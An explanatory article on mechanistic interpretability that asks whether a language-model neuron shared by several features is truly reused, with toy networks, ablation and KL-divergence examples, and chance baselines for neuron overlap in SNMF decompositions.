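# Neurons as reusable computational primitives: what it means for one neuron to take part in several features, and how to test it

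## What are neurons and features in a language model?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a probability. Its makers choose the architecture and the training procedure. Training then sets the model's parameters, the billions of numbers it uses to calculate those probabilities, and nobody writes down what they are for. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find out by studying how a model's parameters and internal activity relate to its behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field.

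Neurons are parts of a language model's network. Features are patterns that researchers find in the activity of many neurons at once, and each pattern stands for something, such as a language or a plural noun. The same neuron often takes part in several features, and researchers disagree about what that overlap means.

### The MLP layer as a sum over neurons

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which transforms the information at each position separately. Information passes between blocks through the residual stream, a vector (a list of numbers) that the model keeps for each position. Every block reads this vector and adds its output to it. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues,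 2026) defines the stream as the token's initial vector plus everything that the blocks have added so far.

A neuron, in the sense that matters here, is one hidden unit of an MLP block. If **h** is the vector that the block reads, the block's output is a sum with one term per neuron, which Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, write (leaving out constant bias terms) as

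MLP(**h**) = Σᵢ aᵢ **v**ᵢ, with aᵢ = σ(**k**ᵢ · **h**)

The vector **k**ᵢ is the neuron's read vector. Its dot product with **h** is large when the stream points the same way as **k**ᵢ. The neuron then applies a nonlinear function σ to the result. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The output is the activation aᵢ, a single number. The neuron multiplies its write vector **v**ᵢ by aᵢ and adds the product to the stream.

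Suppose the stream has only two dimensions and the block only two neurons, with ReLU as σ.

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Read vector **k** | (1, 1) | (1, −1) |
| Write vector **v** | (0, 2) | (1, −1) |
| Activation when **h** = (2, 1) | 3 | 1 |
| Activation when **h** = (1, 2) | 3 | 0 |

For **h** = (2, 1), the block's output is 3 × (0, 2) + 1 × (1, −1) = (1, 5), and the stream moves from (2, 1) to (3, 6). For **h** = (1, 2), neuron 2's dot product is −1, which ReLU turns into 0, so only neuron 1 writes to the stream, adding (0, 6). Training fixed the read and write vectors, so only the activations differ between the two inputs. A neuron can directly change the stream only by adding a multiple of its write vector.

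Real blocks are much larger. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) count 86,016 neurons, or 14,336 per layer, in six layers of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta.

We single out the hidden units, rather than another set of axes that could describe the same activity, because σ acts on each unit separately. Interpretability researchers therefore call the hidden units a privileged basis. Nothing in the residual stream treats its coordinates separately in this way, so there is less reason to expect any one coordinate to mean something. The distinction matters in practice. When Arora and colleagues looked for the smallest set of units that accounts for a grammatical behaviour, they needed about a hundred times fewer hidden units than coordinates of the MLP's output.

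Many recent models, including Llama 3, use a gated version of the block, in which each neuron has two read vectors. One gives a gate value g and the other gives a value u, and the activation is a = σ(g) × u. Since u can be negative, so can the activation. Suppose neuron 1 has the write vector (0, 2) and σ(g) = 2. If u = 1.5, the activation is 3 and the neuron writes (0, 6). If u = −1.5, the activation is −3 and it writes (0, −6). If the upward direction made the word "is" more likely, the same neuron would make "is" more likely on some inputs and less likely on others.

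*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) treats each gated neuron as two features, one for each sign of its activation, and works out which inputs produce each sign. When g is large and positive, σ(g) is close to g, so the activation is close to the product gu, which equals ¼[(u + g)² − (u − g)²]. Strong positive activations therefore come from inputs that line up with the sum of the two read vectors, and strong negative ones from inputs that line up with their difference. These two directions are nearly perpendicular in real models, so the inputs that produce strong positive activations may have little in common with those that produce strong negative ones. Counting shared neurons without regard to sign can therefore treat two different roles as one.

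### Features and the procedures that find them

The word "feature" has no settled definition. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) uses it for a property of the input that most people would recognise, such as being Python code. Barez and colleagues use it for a structure in the model's activity that predicts a concept and causally affects behaviour related to that concept. Their definition separates the structure inside the model from the property it represents, and only the structure can include neurons. In practice the structure is usually a direction in activation space or, equivalently inside an MLP, a list of weights over neurons. For example, the list (3, 1) over the two toy neurons is a candidate feature. It writes 3**v**₁ + 1**v**₂ = (1, 5) into the stream, and both neurons participate in it, meaning that both have a non-negligible weight.

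Researchers usually find features with a decomposition, a procedure that expresses a layer's activity as a sum of features. The toy block produced two activity patterns, (3, 1) and (3, 0). If we treat each pattern as a feature, neuron 1 participates in two features and neuron 2 in one. If we instead choose (1, 0) and (0, 1) as the features, the first input's activity is three parts of (1, 0) plus one part of (0, 1), and no neuron participates in more than one feature. Both decompositions reproduce the activity exactly, so the activity alone doesn't determine whether neuron 1 is shared. Most methods also favour having few active features per input, which here favours the decomposition with the shared neuron.

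The best-known procedure is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to reconstruct activations from a few active features out of a large dictionary. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, approximated each activation vector **x** as

**x** ≈ **b** + Σᵢ fᵢ(**x**) **d**ᵢ

where **b** is a constant, **d**ᵢ is the direction of feature i, and fᵢ(**x**) is how strongly that feature is active. Their training objective penalised two things at once, the reconstruction error and the total amount of feature activity, which drives most fᵢ to zero on any given input. They applied it to a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, trained on 8 billion activation vectors, and tried dictionaries from 512 to 131,072 features. Because they decomposed the hidden activations themselves, each direction **d**ᵢ is a list of weights over neurons, and one can read participation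 straight off it. An SAE trained on the residual stream offers no such list. Shafran and colleagues also work on hidden activations, with a matrix method (semi-nonnegative matrix factorization, SNMF) that builds each feature as a sparse group of neurons.

A transcoder takes the MLP's input and learns to predict its output through a few active features, so that it can replace the layer. Given **h** = (2, 1), a transcoder for the toy block should return something close to (1, 5) without computing the two neurons' activations. Each feature has its own read direction and write direction, and the training objective doesn't require these to match any neuron's.

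A polysemantic neuron responds to several apparently unrelated concepts. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron in their small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Ideally, a decomposition would give each of these its own feature. The concepts may still have something in common that nobody has spotted, and Gurnee and colleagues point out that whether a neuron is polysemantic depends on what one counts as a single feature. Barez and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which intervening on the neuron must also change the model's behaviour for each concept. This excludes a neuron that, for example, activates on Korean text but does nothing useful there.

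### Removing a neuron and measuring the effect

Testing whether a neuron does anything useful requires an intervention. The standard one is ablation, which removes a component's contribution. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. In the toy block with **h** = (2, 1), zero-ablating neuron 2 changes the output from (1, 5) to (0, 6). Mean ablation instead sets the activation to its average over some set of inputs. Neuron 2 averages 0.5 over the two inputs in the table, so mean ablation gives (0.5, 5.5). Zero ablation is simpler, but as Arora and colleagues note, it may put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, which could itself cause some of the damage. They use mean ablation in their main evaluations, while Shilov and colleagues use zero ablation.

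The change in the block's output matters only so far as it changes the prediction. KL divergence puts a number on that. If p is the model's distribution over next tokens before the intervention and q the distribution after it, then

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(t) log [p(t) / q(t)]

with the sum running over all tokens t. Zero means no change. Suppose the model gives "is" a probability of 0.8 and "are" 0.2. An ablation that levels them to 0.5 each has a KL divergence of 0.19 (with natural logarithms), and one that swaps them has 0.83. The number gives the size of the change and leaves out its direction, so two ablations with equal KL divergence may have done quite different things to the prediction.

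For example, Shilov and colleagues found six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, spread over six layers, that make the model follow the article "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. Removing them changes the model's top choice after "Diagnostic services play an" from "essential", with probability 0.75, to "crucial", with probability 0.33. Over a random sample of prompts that end in "an", removing the six gave a median KL divergence of 4.99, while removing six randomly chosen neurons left most predictions nearly unchanged. In the reverse test, they kept the six, along with four neurons that are influential on a large share of all prompts, and removed every other MLP neuron in those six layers. The median KL divergence was then only 0.053.

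### Shared neurons from the 1980s to 2026

David Rumelhart, James McClelland and their colleagues made distributed representation a theme of *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986). In a distributed representation, each concept is a pattern over many units, and each unit belongs to many patterns. One advantage is that the same number of units can represent more concepts. Four units can represent four concepts if each concept has its own unit, or six if each concept is a pair of active units, in which case each unit takes part in three. Paul Smolensky argued in the same period that the concepts a network computes with need not correspond to its individual neurons, and Arora and colleagues open their paper with his point forty years later.

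Most of that early discussion was theoretical, and the empirical evidence came from vision models. According to the Alignment Forum essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that individual neurons seemed no easier to interpret than random mixtures of neurons, and later researchers found neurons that fired on unrelated things. A common example is a neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

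In 2023, researchers studied language models in the same way. Gurnee and colleagues tested over 100 properties in seven models. They found that early layers were full of neurons that each fire on many unrelated word sequences, while middle layers had neurons that seemed dedicated to a single property, such as Python code. Bricken and colleagues concluded more broadly that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, and proposed using learned features instead. Much of the field then adopted SAEs, and later transcoders.

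In 2026 several groups returned to studying neurons. Arora and colleagues showed that about 200 neurons are enough to account almost completely for a model's subject–verb agreement on a standard test, which is roughly the number of SAE features needed. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 published transcoders and found that many of the learned features were near-copies of single neurons. In late layers these copies accounted for around half of all feature activity, and for more in some models. These results do not return neurons to the position they had before 2023, because transcoder features still did better in other comparisons. When Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that detect particular two-word phrases, they found a transcoder feature that actually fired on the phrase in 75.6% of cases, but found such a neuron in almost none. They also found individual neurons about as easy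 to interpret as transcoder features at their strongest activations, but noticeably harder over their full range.

Still, if neurons are useful units for at least part of what a model does, we need to explain the overlap between features in terms of neurons. In the toy block, neuron 1 had the same weight in (3, 1) and (3, 0) and wrote the same vector with the same strength on both inputs. It may have done the same job both times, but the arithmetic would be the same if the two inputs were unrelated, or if the model could have done without neuron 1 on one of them. We therefore can't tell from the overlap alone whether the model is reusing a neuron that appears in several features.

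## How does reusing a neuron differ from sharing it?

Two features share a neuron when it participates in both. The model reuses that neuron if the neuron also makes the same useful contribution to both. Sharing is much easier to observe than reuse, so people often infer reuse from sharing alone.

The claim that a neuron "is involved in" both Monday and Tuesday could mean any of four things, listed here from weakest to strongest.

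| Claim | What it says about the neuron | How to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Response | It is active on text about Monday and on text about Tuesday | Record its activations on both |
| Participation | It has a non-negligible weight in a Monday feature and in a Tuesday feature | Decompose the layer's activity and read off the weights |
| Causal importance | The model handles both features differently without it | Remove it and compare the model's behaviour on both |
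| Reuse | It makes the same useful contribution to both features | Remove it, and also work out what its output does for each feature |

Each claim can be true while the one below it is false. For example, a neuron can respond to a concept without helping to represent it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 study in which Bolukbasi and colleagues collected the inputs that most strongly activated various directions. They found coherent themes about as often for random directions as for trained neurons. If arbitrary mixtures of neurons also seem to have themes, a theme in one neuron's top examples is weak evidence that the neuron represents anything.

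Participation describes a neuron's activity but doesn't establish that the activity has any effect. The matrix method of Shafran and colleagues, for example, chooses neuron groups that reconstruct the activations as closely as possible, without considering the model's predictions. A neuron could therefore have a large weight in a feature even if no later layer uses the vector it writes. Even a clean readout of a property doesn't show that the model uses it. Hänni and colleagues (2024), as described by Shi and colleagues, showed that a simple readout can recover the AND of every pair of inputs to a suitable MLP layer with random weights, even though the layer hasn't been trained to compute anything.

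Causal importance is also not enough to show reuse. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* describes an experiment that removed a processor's transistors one at a time and checked which video games would still start. Removing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped every game, while removing any one of 1,565 others had no effect. Removing some transistors stopped only one game, such as Donkey Kong, even though the transistors belong to simple circuits, such as adders, that are not specific to any game. The experiment correctly identified which transistors each game needed, but not what those transistors did.

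Li and Subramani (2026) raise the same problem for language models in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*. They argue that a component may matter to two tasks simply because every task needs it. Their objection is to earlier studies, which found that two tasks depended on many of the same components and inferred that the model solved both with the same algorithm.

### A neuron's output direction never changes

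Reuse requires the neuron to contribute the same thing to both features. Comparing what the neuron writes on Monday text with what it writes on Tuesday text can't test this, because the write vector is fixed. Even a neuron that responds to both Korean text and academic citations writes the same direction for both.

Only the size of a neuron's output and, in gated neurons, its sign can vary. The sign is worth checking first, because a neuron whose activation is positive on text about Monday and negative on text about Tuesday probably plays a different role in each.

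Unlike a single neuron, an attention head or a whole MLP block can write different directions on different inputs. Finding that one of them wrote the same direction for two tasks would therefore be more informative than finding only that the tasks share it. Li and Subramani found 17 components of Llama-3.2-3B that mattered to all six tasks they studied, and 14 of these were entire MLP blocks. Each block contains thousands of neurons, so two tasks could both depend on a block while using different neurons.

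We know in advance that a single neuron's output is the same for both features, but we need to find out whether that output helps them. It may serve both, or it may be partly an error in each that other neurons have to cancel.

### Two networks with the same participation table

We can compare two small networks with three neurons each. In both, neuron 1 takes part in two features, neuron 2 only in the first and neuron 3 only in the second. Every participating neuron has an activation of 1. We assume that later layers read each axis of the stream separately, so a number on the "Monday" axis affects only what the model does about Monday.

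| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Axes of the stream | day, Monday, Tuesday | Korean text, citations |
| Neuron 1 writes | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Neuron 2 writes | (0, 1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Neuron 3 writes | (0, 0, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| First feature (neurons 1 and 2) | (1, 1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Second feature (neurons 1 and 3) | (1, 0, 1) | (0, 2) |
| First feature without neuron 1 | (0, 1, 0) | (1, −1) |
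| Second feature without neuron 1 | (0, 0, 1) | (−1, 1) |

Network A reuses neuron 1, because the neuron writes "day" and both features need that. Without neuron 1, the first feature still contains "Monday" at full strength but no longer contains the information that Monday is a day. The second feature loses the same "day" information.

In network B, the first feature should write 2 on the Korean axis and nothing on the citations axis. Neuron 1 supplies half of the Korean signal, along with an unwanted 1 on the citations axis, which neuron 2 cancels. Removing neuron 1 halves the Korean signal and turns neuron 2's correction into an error of −1 on the citations axis. The same happens to the second feature with the axes swapped. Neuron 1 matters to both features, but the useful parts of its output, (1, 0) for Korean text and (0, 1) for citations, do not overlap.

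We can't distinguish the two networks with a participation table or by measuring how much damage the ablation does. In network A, removing neuron 1 takes a vector of length 1 away from a feature of length 1.41. In network B, it takes a vector of length 1.41 away from a feature of length 2. In both cases, the removed vector is 71% as long as the feature, and the remaining vector points 45° away from the original. To tell the networks apart, we have to look at which axes changed and know what later layers do with them.

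Network A also helps to separate reusing a representation from reusing a computation. Both of its features contain the "day" direction. If an earlier layer had already written "day" into the stream, both features could use it without neuron 1, and the model would be reusing a representation. Reusing a neuron means reusing a computation, because the neuron has to read the stream and produce the signal each time. *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations*, a neuroscience paper, makes a similar distinction. It notes that earlier studies of humans, other primates and rodents had mostly shown the reuse of representations, while the circuits behind reused computations remained largely unknown.

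### A trained network that resembles network B

Sharing without reuse can also arise through training. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, trained a network with 100 inputs, about two of which were non-zero at a time. The network had to apply ReLU to each input and output the result, but it had only 50 neurons, too few for each input to have its own.

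When trained to minimise the usual squared error, the network learned to handle half of its 100 inputs and ignored the other half. When trained to minimise the fourth power of the error, which penalises a few large errors much more heavily than many small ones, it handled all 100 about equally well. Each input then activated 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron responded to 10 to 12 inputs.

Each neuron writes mainly to the outputs that belong to the inputs it serves. When one of those inputs is active, the neuron contributes to the correct output and leaks into about ten others. The network still gets roughly the right answer because all of the active input's neurons write to the correct output, but only a few write to any other given output. It also undershoots the correct value slightly, which keeps the leakage small. The remaining errors are tolerable, but they don't cancel exactly as they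 do in Network B.

The inputs were random numbers with no common property for a neuron to detect. Which inputs shared which neurons also mattered little. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim replaced the learned assignment of neurons to inputs with one they generated themselves, in which any two inputs shared few neurons. Their best version had a loss only about 12% higher than the trained network's. Every neuron in a network can therefore have a participation count of ten or more even if the network reuses none of them.

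This network is tiny and its task is artificial, so it shows what is possible but not what is common in language models. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) mentions some indirect evidence from larger models. In another paper, the same two researchers disturbed the activity of large language models and found signs that the models correct errors for specific features. That would make sense if features often leak into one another, although the error correction could have other causes.

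### Other explanations for a shared neuron

If a decomposition finds neuron 1 in two features, there are at least five possible explanations besides reuse, and several are compatible with reuse.

- Packing: the model represents more features than it has neurons, so unrelated features end up on overlapping sets of neurons. For two features that overlap only for this reason, packing excludes reuse. The same neuron could still supply "day" to Monday and Tuesday while causing an error in an unrelated feature, so reuse belongs to a neuron together with particular features. Unrelated features on one neuron also don't prove that the model was short of neurons. Network B has three neurons for two features, and Barez and colleagues warn more generally against inferring superposition from polysemantic neurons.

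- Redundancy: several neurons do work that any of them could do. If network A had a fourth neuron that also wrote "day", the model might manage without neuron 1. Both neurons could nevertheless supply "day" to both features, so redundancy is compatible with reuse, although it makes reuse harder to detect by ablation.

- Mixing: the decomposition merged distinct features or split a single one, and neuron 1 appears in two features only for that reason. In that case the overlap tells us about the method and not about the model. Mixing can also hide a neuron that the model does reuse, so evidence of mixing doesn't count against reuse elsewhere in the layer.

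- Neurons that are active on almost every input: these will have weight in many features, whatever the features are. The attention heads offer a comparable case. One head that Li and Subramani found in the circuits of all six tasks sends 7.9 times more attention to the marker at the start of the text than to the prompt itself. A neuron of this sort may well make the same useful contribution everywhere, which would satisfy the definition of reuse, but it wouldn't show any special connection between Monday and Tuesday.

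- Several labels for one broader feature: what researchers have labelled "Monday" and "Tuesday" may be a single feature, "day", that appeared in two sets of examples. If neurons 2 and 3 do nothing, there is only one feature and no reuse across features. If they do make a difference, we can call neuron 1 a dedicated "day" neuron or a neuron that the model reuses for each weekday, and both descriptions are correct.

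The broader feature may be a word's form rather than its meaning. A neuron that seems to serve both finance and rivers may be responding to the word "bank". *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) measures this by comparing the neuron overlap between two senses of the same word with the overlap between two different words that have the same meaning. If the senses of one word overlap more, the neurons are responding partly to the word's form, and a count of shared concepts will overstate how many unrelated things they do.

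Shafran and colleagues describe combinations of neurons that the model reuses across related features, and they support this by intervening on weekday neurons. That is better evidence than a participation table, but they intervened on a whole group of neurons at once. A group as a whole can supply "day" even if some of its members contribute errors that the others cancel. In network B, for example, neurons 1 and 2 together write a clean Korean signal, though neither does so alone.

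### Can the same output play different roles?

Our conclusion about network B assumes that later layers read each axis separately. Suppose they instead read two diagonal directions, (1, 1) and (1, −1). Neuron 1 then writes a clean signal for "Korean text or citations", which both features depend on. Neurons 2 and 3 write opposite values of a signal that indicates which of the two is present. Network B is now a version of network A, although its three neurons haven't changed.

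This suggests an objection to the idea of reuse. If a neuron's function depends on what reads its output, the same output could do different jobs in different contexts, and it would make little sense to speak of "the" contribution a neuron makes. De Wit and Matheson (2022), in *Context-sensitive computational mechanistic explanation in cognitive neuroscience*, make this argument about brain regions, using Klein's example of the pistons in a truck. When the engine is driving the truck, a piston compresses fuel and air and passes the force of the explosion to the crankshaft. When the driver uses the engine brake, the same piston uses the motion of the wheels to compress air, which slows the truck. The piston's function depends on the ignition system and valve timing, which are not part of the piston.

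Many neuroscientists would respond that the region performs one abstract operation in every context. De Wit and Matheson don't think this helps. Someone may always discover a behaviour that the description doesn't fit, and a description vague enough to fit every behaviour will fit many other regions equally well.

Penner-Wilger and Anderson (2013), in *The relation between finger gnosis and mathematical ability*, defend the view that de Wit and Matheson reject. They distinguish a circuit's working, the low-level operation it performs, from its uses, the abilities it contributes to. They compare the circuit to a sorting routine that several programs use. The routine sorts lists in every program, whatever the sorted list is for. They also accept that one representation can mean different things to different readers. For example, 1001 means one thousand and one if read as decimal and nine if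 read as binary.

The distinction suits MLP neurons better than brain regions. Penner-Wilger and Anderson have to guess the working of the circuit they think fingers and numbers share, and de Wit and Matheson doubt that such a circuit has just one. For an MLP neuron, we can read the working directly from the model's parameters. But a fixed working can't establish reuse by itself, because every neuron has one. If it could, neuron 1 in the original network B would count as reused too.

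A better reply is to consider the later neurons too, since their read vectors are also fixed. If neuron 1 in network A writes (1, 0, 0) and a later neuron has the read vector (1, 0, 0), then neuron 1 adds 1 to that neuron's dot product on both Monday text and Tuesday text. (Most models rescale the stream before each block, which changes the amount.) Whether this changes the later neuron's activation depends on the context. If the rest of the stream contributes 2, the activation rises from 2 to 3. If the rest contributes −5, ReLU gives zero with or without neuron 1.

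We can therefore test which later components respond to neuron 1's output on Monday text and which respond on Tuesday text. If the same ones respond, and the response helps the model in both cases, then neuron 1 makes the same contribution to both features, however we choose to describe it. If different ones respond, neuron 1 is like the piston, and we should say that the two features share its computation but use it for different purposes.

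This is laborious in a real model, because one neuron's output can reach thousands of later neurons, and attention heads can carry it to other token positions. It also limits what we can claim about reuse. De Wit and Matheson recommend starting from a particular behaviour and asking which parts it needs, rather than starting from a part and asking what it does in general. The same advice applies to claims about neurons. We can test whether a neuron supplies "day" to the Monday and Tuesday features on ordinary text, but calling it "the model's day neuron" also makes a claim about inputs that nobody has tried.

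## Do features share more neurons than chance predicts?

Features with related meanings appear to share more neurons than unrelated features do, at least for the days of the week, the case researchers have examined most closely. It is less clear whether neurons in general take part in more features than they would by chance. A decomposition can put most neurons into several features even if it picks them at random, and nobody seems to have published the counts that would settle the question.

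The weekday evidence comes from the study that Shafran and colleagues presented at a computational linguistics conference in July 2026. Its earlier version, *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2025), describes the method and experiments in full.

### How SNMF builds features from neurons

SNMF starts from a table A of activations, with one row for each neuron in a layer and one column for each token of text. It approximates A as the product of two smaller tables:

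A ≈ ZY

Each column of Z is a feature, written as a list of weights over the layer's neurons. Each column of Y gives the amount of each feature in one token's activity. The entries of Y can't be negative, so the method can only add features together. The weights in Z can be negative because activations can be, which is why the method is called "semi" nonnegative.

Suppose a layer has three neurons, and we record their activations on three tokens.

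| | "Monday" | "Tuesday" | "weekdays" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Neuron 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Neuron 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Two features reproduce this table exactly. One has the weights (2, 1, 0) and the other (2, 0, 1), so neuron 1 takes part in both. The activity on "Monday" is twice the first feature, the activity on "Tuesday" is the second feature, and the activity on "weekdays" is the sum of the two.

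In a real layer the match is only approximate, and the method has to search for it. Shafran and colleagues fill Z and Y with random numbers and then repeat three steps thousands of times:

1. Hold Y fixed and calculate the Z that fits best, which is Z = AYᵀ(YYᵀ + λI)⁻¹. The small constant λ keeps the calculation stable.
2. In each column of Z, keep the p% of weights that are largest in absolute value and set the rest to zero.
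3. Hold Z fixed and multiply each entry of Y by a factor that reduces the error. The factor is never negative, so Y stays nonnegative.

The second step makes each feature a small group of neurons. Shafran and colleagues set p to 1% for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B (an open model from Google) and to 5% for GPT-2 Small, an older and much smaller model from OpenAI. Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons per layer and GPT-2 Small has 3,072, so a feature contains about 150 neurons in either model. The search can find different features when it starts from different random points.

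Each feature is a weighted list of neurons, so the neurons' write vectors also give the feature an output direction. We can therefore study both which inputs activate a feature and how the feature affects the model's predictions.

Shafran and colleagues used a small training set of 200 sentences. They took 20 concepts from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE features, and asked GPT-4o-mini to write ten sentences for each. They ran the models on these sentences and extracted k = 100, 200, 300 or 400 features from each layer they studied. Even k = 100 gives five features per labelled concept, although the sentences also contain other concepts.

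Shafran and colleagues first tested whether the features detect concepts. GPT-4o-mini described each feature from the text that activated it most strongly, then wrote five sentences that fit the description and five that didn't. The feature's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its average similarity to the model's activity on the fitting sentences to its average similarity on the others. More than 75% of features scored above zero, meaning they matched the fitting sentences better. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average score was 2.99 in the first layer, 0.81 in layer 12 and 0.48 in layer 31, which correspond to ratios of about 20, 2.2 and 1.6 if the logarithms are natural. Published SAEs did about as well or slightly worse. SAEs of the same size that Shafran and colleagues trained on the same 200 sentences did worse, but they say these were hard to train on so little data.

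They then tested whether amplifying a feature steers the model towards its concept. The model continued the words "I think that" eight times at each of seven strengths, both with the feature added and with it subtracted, for 112 continuations in total. GPT-4o-mini rated each continuation from 0 to 2 for fluency and for how strongly it expressed the concept, and they kept each feature's best result. SNMF features beat SAE features in every layer tested, and often matched or beat a method that requires knowing the concept in advance and subtracts the average activity on neutral sentences from the average activity on sentences about the concept. But steering worked only modestly, with a combined score for concept and fluency that averaged 0.45 out of 2 in Llama-3.1-8B's best layer.

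These two tests support SNMF as a way to find meaningful groups of neurons. Barez and colleagues also consider it competitive with SAEs in small evaluations, though they note that large-scale comparisons are scarce. But a group of 150 neurons could detect and steer equally well whether it shared all or none of its neurons with other groups, so we need other evidence about sharing.

### How much sharing would chance produce?

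Shafran and colleagues write that a single neuron may participate in multiple concepts. At many of their settings, most neurons would do so even if SNMF chose neurons at random, so finding that most do would not show that features share more neurons than chance predicts.

The average participation count depends only on the settings, not on what the model has learned. If each of k features keeps a fraction p of a layer's d neurons, there are kpd feature-neuron pairs, or an average of kp features per neuron. With k = 400 and p = 1%, the average neuron is in four features.

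We can also work out how many neurons would be in two or more features. If each feature picks its neurons at random, a given neuron stays out of all k features with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. It is in exactly one with probability kp(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹, because there are k features it could be in and it must stay out of the other k − 1. The probability that it is in at least two is whatever remains:

P(two or more) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ − kp(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹

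For k = 100 and p = 1%, this is 1 − 0.366 − 0.370 = 0.264. The table gives the results for this and other settings.

| Features (k) | Neurons kept per feature (p) | Average features per neuron (kp) | Neurons in no feature | Neurons in two or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1 | 37% | 26% |
| 200 | 1% | 2 | 13% | 60% |
| 300 | 1% | 3 | 5% | 80% |
| 400 | 1% | 4 | 2% | 91% |
| 100 | 5% | 5 | 0.6% | 96% |

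A finding that 90% of neurons serve several features would be striking at k = 100 and p = 1%, but at k = 400 we would expect it from random choice. The last row uses the value of p that Shafran and colleagues chose for GPT-2 Small. With that value, 90% would be slightly less sharing than chance predicts.

We can't tell which value of p is right from the quality of the features. When Shafran and colleagues raised p from 1% to 10% in Llama-3.1-8B, concept detection got worse in some layers and better in others, and steering got somewhat worse. With k = 100, the same change raises the average participation count from 1 to 10. A researcher could therefore make neurons look ten times more shared by changing a setting that only modestly affects how well the features work.

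Even at a fixed setting, the percentage of neurons in two or more features can make sharing look rare when a few neurons are heavily shared. Suppose k = 100 and p = 1%, and the method draws every feature's neurons from the same tenth of the layer. Those neurons are in ten features each, but only 10% of all neurons are in two or more, well below the 26% that chance predicts. It is better to publish how many neurons are in no feature, in one, in two and so on, alongside the distribution that chance would give.

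A similar calculation applies to pairs of features. If two features each contain m neurons out of d, each of the first feature's m neurons has a chance of m/d of being in the second. The expected overlap is therefore

m × m/d = m²/d

For Llama-3.1-8B with p = 1%, the overlap expected by chance is 143²/14,336, or about 1.4 neurons. For GPT-2 Small with p = 5%, it is 154²/3,072, or about 7.7, with a standard deviation of about 2.6, so it is ordinary for two features to share eight neurons. One hundred features form 4,950 possible pairs, and a handful of these would share 17 or more neurons by chance. A large overlap is much better evidence if researchers choose the pair for its related meanings before looking at the overlap.

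These formulas unrealistically assume that every neuron is equally likely to be chosen. SNMF keeps the largest weights, so it favors neurons with large activations. If half of GPT-2 Small's neurons were never chosen and the rest were equally likely, the expected overlap would double to about 15, even if the features were unrelated. A fairer baseline would shuffle the neurons among features while keeping each feature's size and the number of features each neuron is in. Because those counts would be fixed, any overlap beyond the baseline would have to come from which features each neuron is in.

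Shabalin and Piotrowski published the closest thing to a participation count. They compared the neurons in one layer of Gemma 3 4B with a transcoder's roughly 262,000 features, and counted how many features closely copied each neuron. Among neurons with at least one copy, the median was 2 copies and the mean was 2.5. These neurons usually had one copy for each sign of the activation, and occasionally a second copy of the same sign.

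This count leaves out features in which the neuron is only one of many contributors, so it is probably far lower than the total number of features the neuron takes part in. The copies were also active only about a third as often as their neurons, so on most of the text that activates a neuron, it is doing something else or nothing useful. Other features may account for some of that activity.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) takes a random sample of features from an SAE with about a million features, trained on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and compares them with every neuron in the preceding layers. For 82% of the sampled features, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. If n independent neurons contributed equally to a feature, each would have a correlation of 1/√n with it, so 0.3 corresponds to about 11 neurons. This suggests that most features draw on many neurons, and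 such features will tend to share some. But real neurons are neither independent nor equal contributors, and a low correlation doesn't show which neurons a feature uses, so we can't derive a participation count from this result.

### Neurons shared by the days of the week

The total amount of sharing depends heavily on the settings, so asking which features share neurons is more informative. If a model builds related concepts from common parts, related features should overlap more than unrelated ones. Shafran and colleagues studied this mainly with the days of the week.

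They first looked for a hierarchy. An OpenAI model wrote 200 sentences about days, months, years and other units of time, and SNMF extracted 400 features from GPT-2 Small's activity on them. They then applied SNMF to the features, reducing them to 200, then 100, then 50. Finally, they adjusted all the levels together to fit the original activations. In the resulting tree, features for single days merged into features for the middle or end of the week, and these merged into a feature for days in general. One intermediate feature responded to Saturday, Sunday and the word "weekend".

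Going from 400 features to 50 forces many to merge, but the days merged specifically with one another. If the 400 features fell at random into 50 groups of eight, any two would share a group only 7/399, or 1.8%, of the time, so the tree is very unlikely to be an accident.

The days might have merged for reasons other than meaning, though. "Monday" and "Tuesday" also appear in the same positions in sentences, follow the same words and start with a capital letter. Shafran and colleagues built more trees from more varied sentences, and in one of them, features with different meanings merged because their syntax was similar. They chose these examples by hand, so we can't tell from them how often features merge by meaning and how often by grammar.

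Next they counted shared neurons directly. They took the features for the seven days of the week, added other features at random, and reduced each to a list of its top neurons. A heatmap shows how many neurons each pair of lists has in common. The day features shared more neurons with one another than with the random features. Among the days, overlap was higher within the weekdays and within the weekend than between the two groups.

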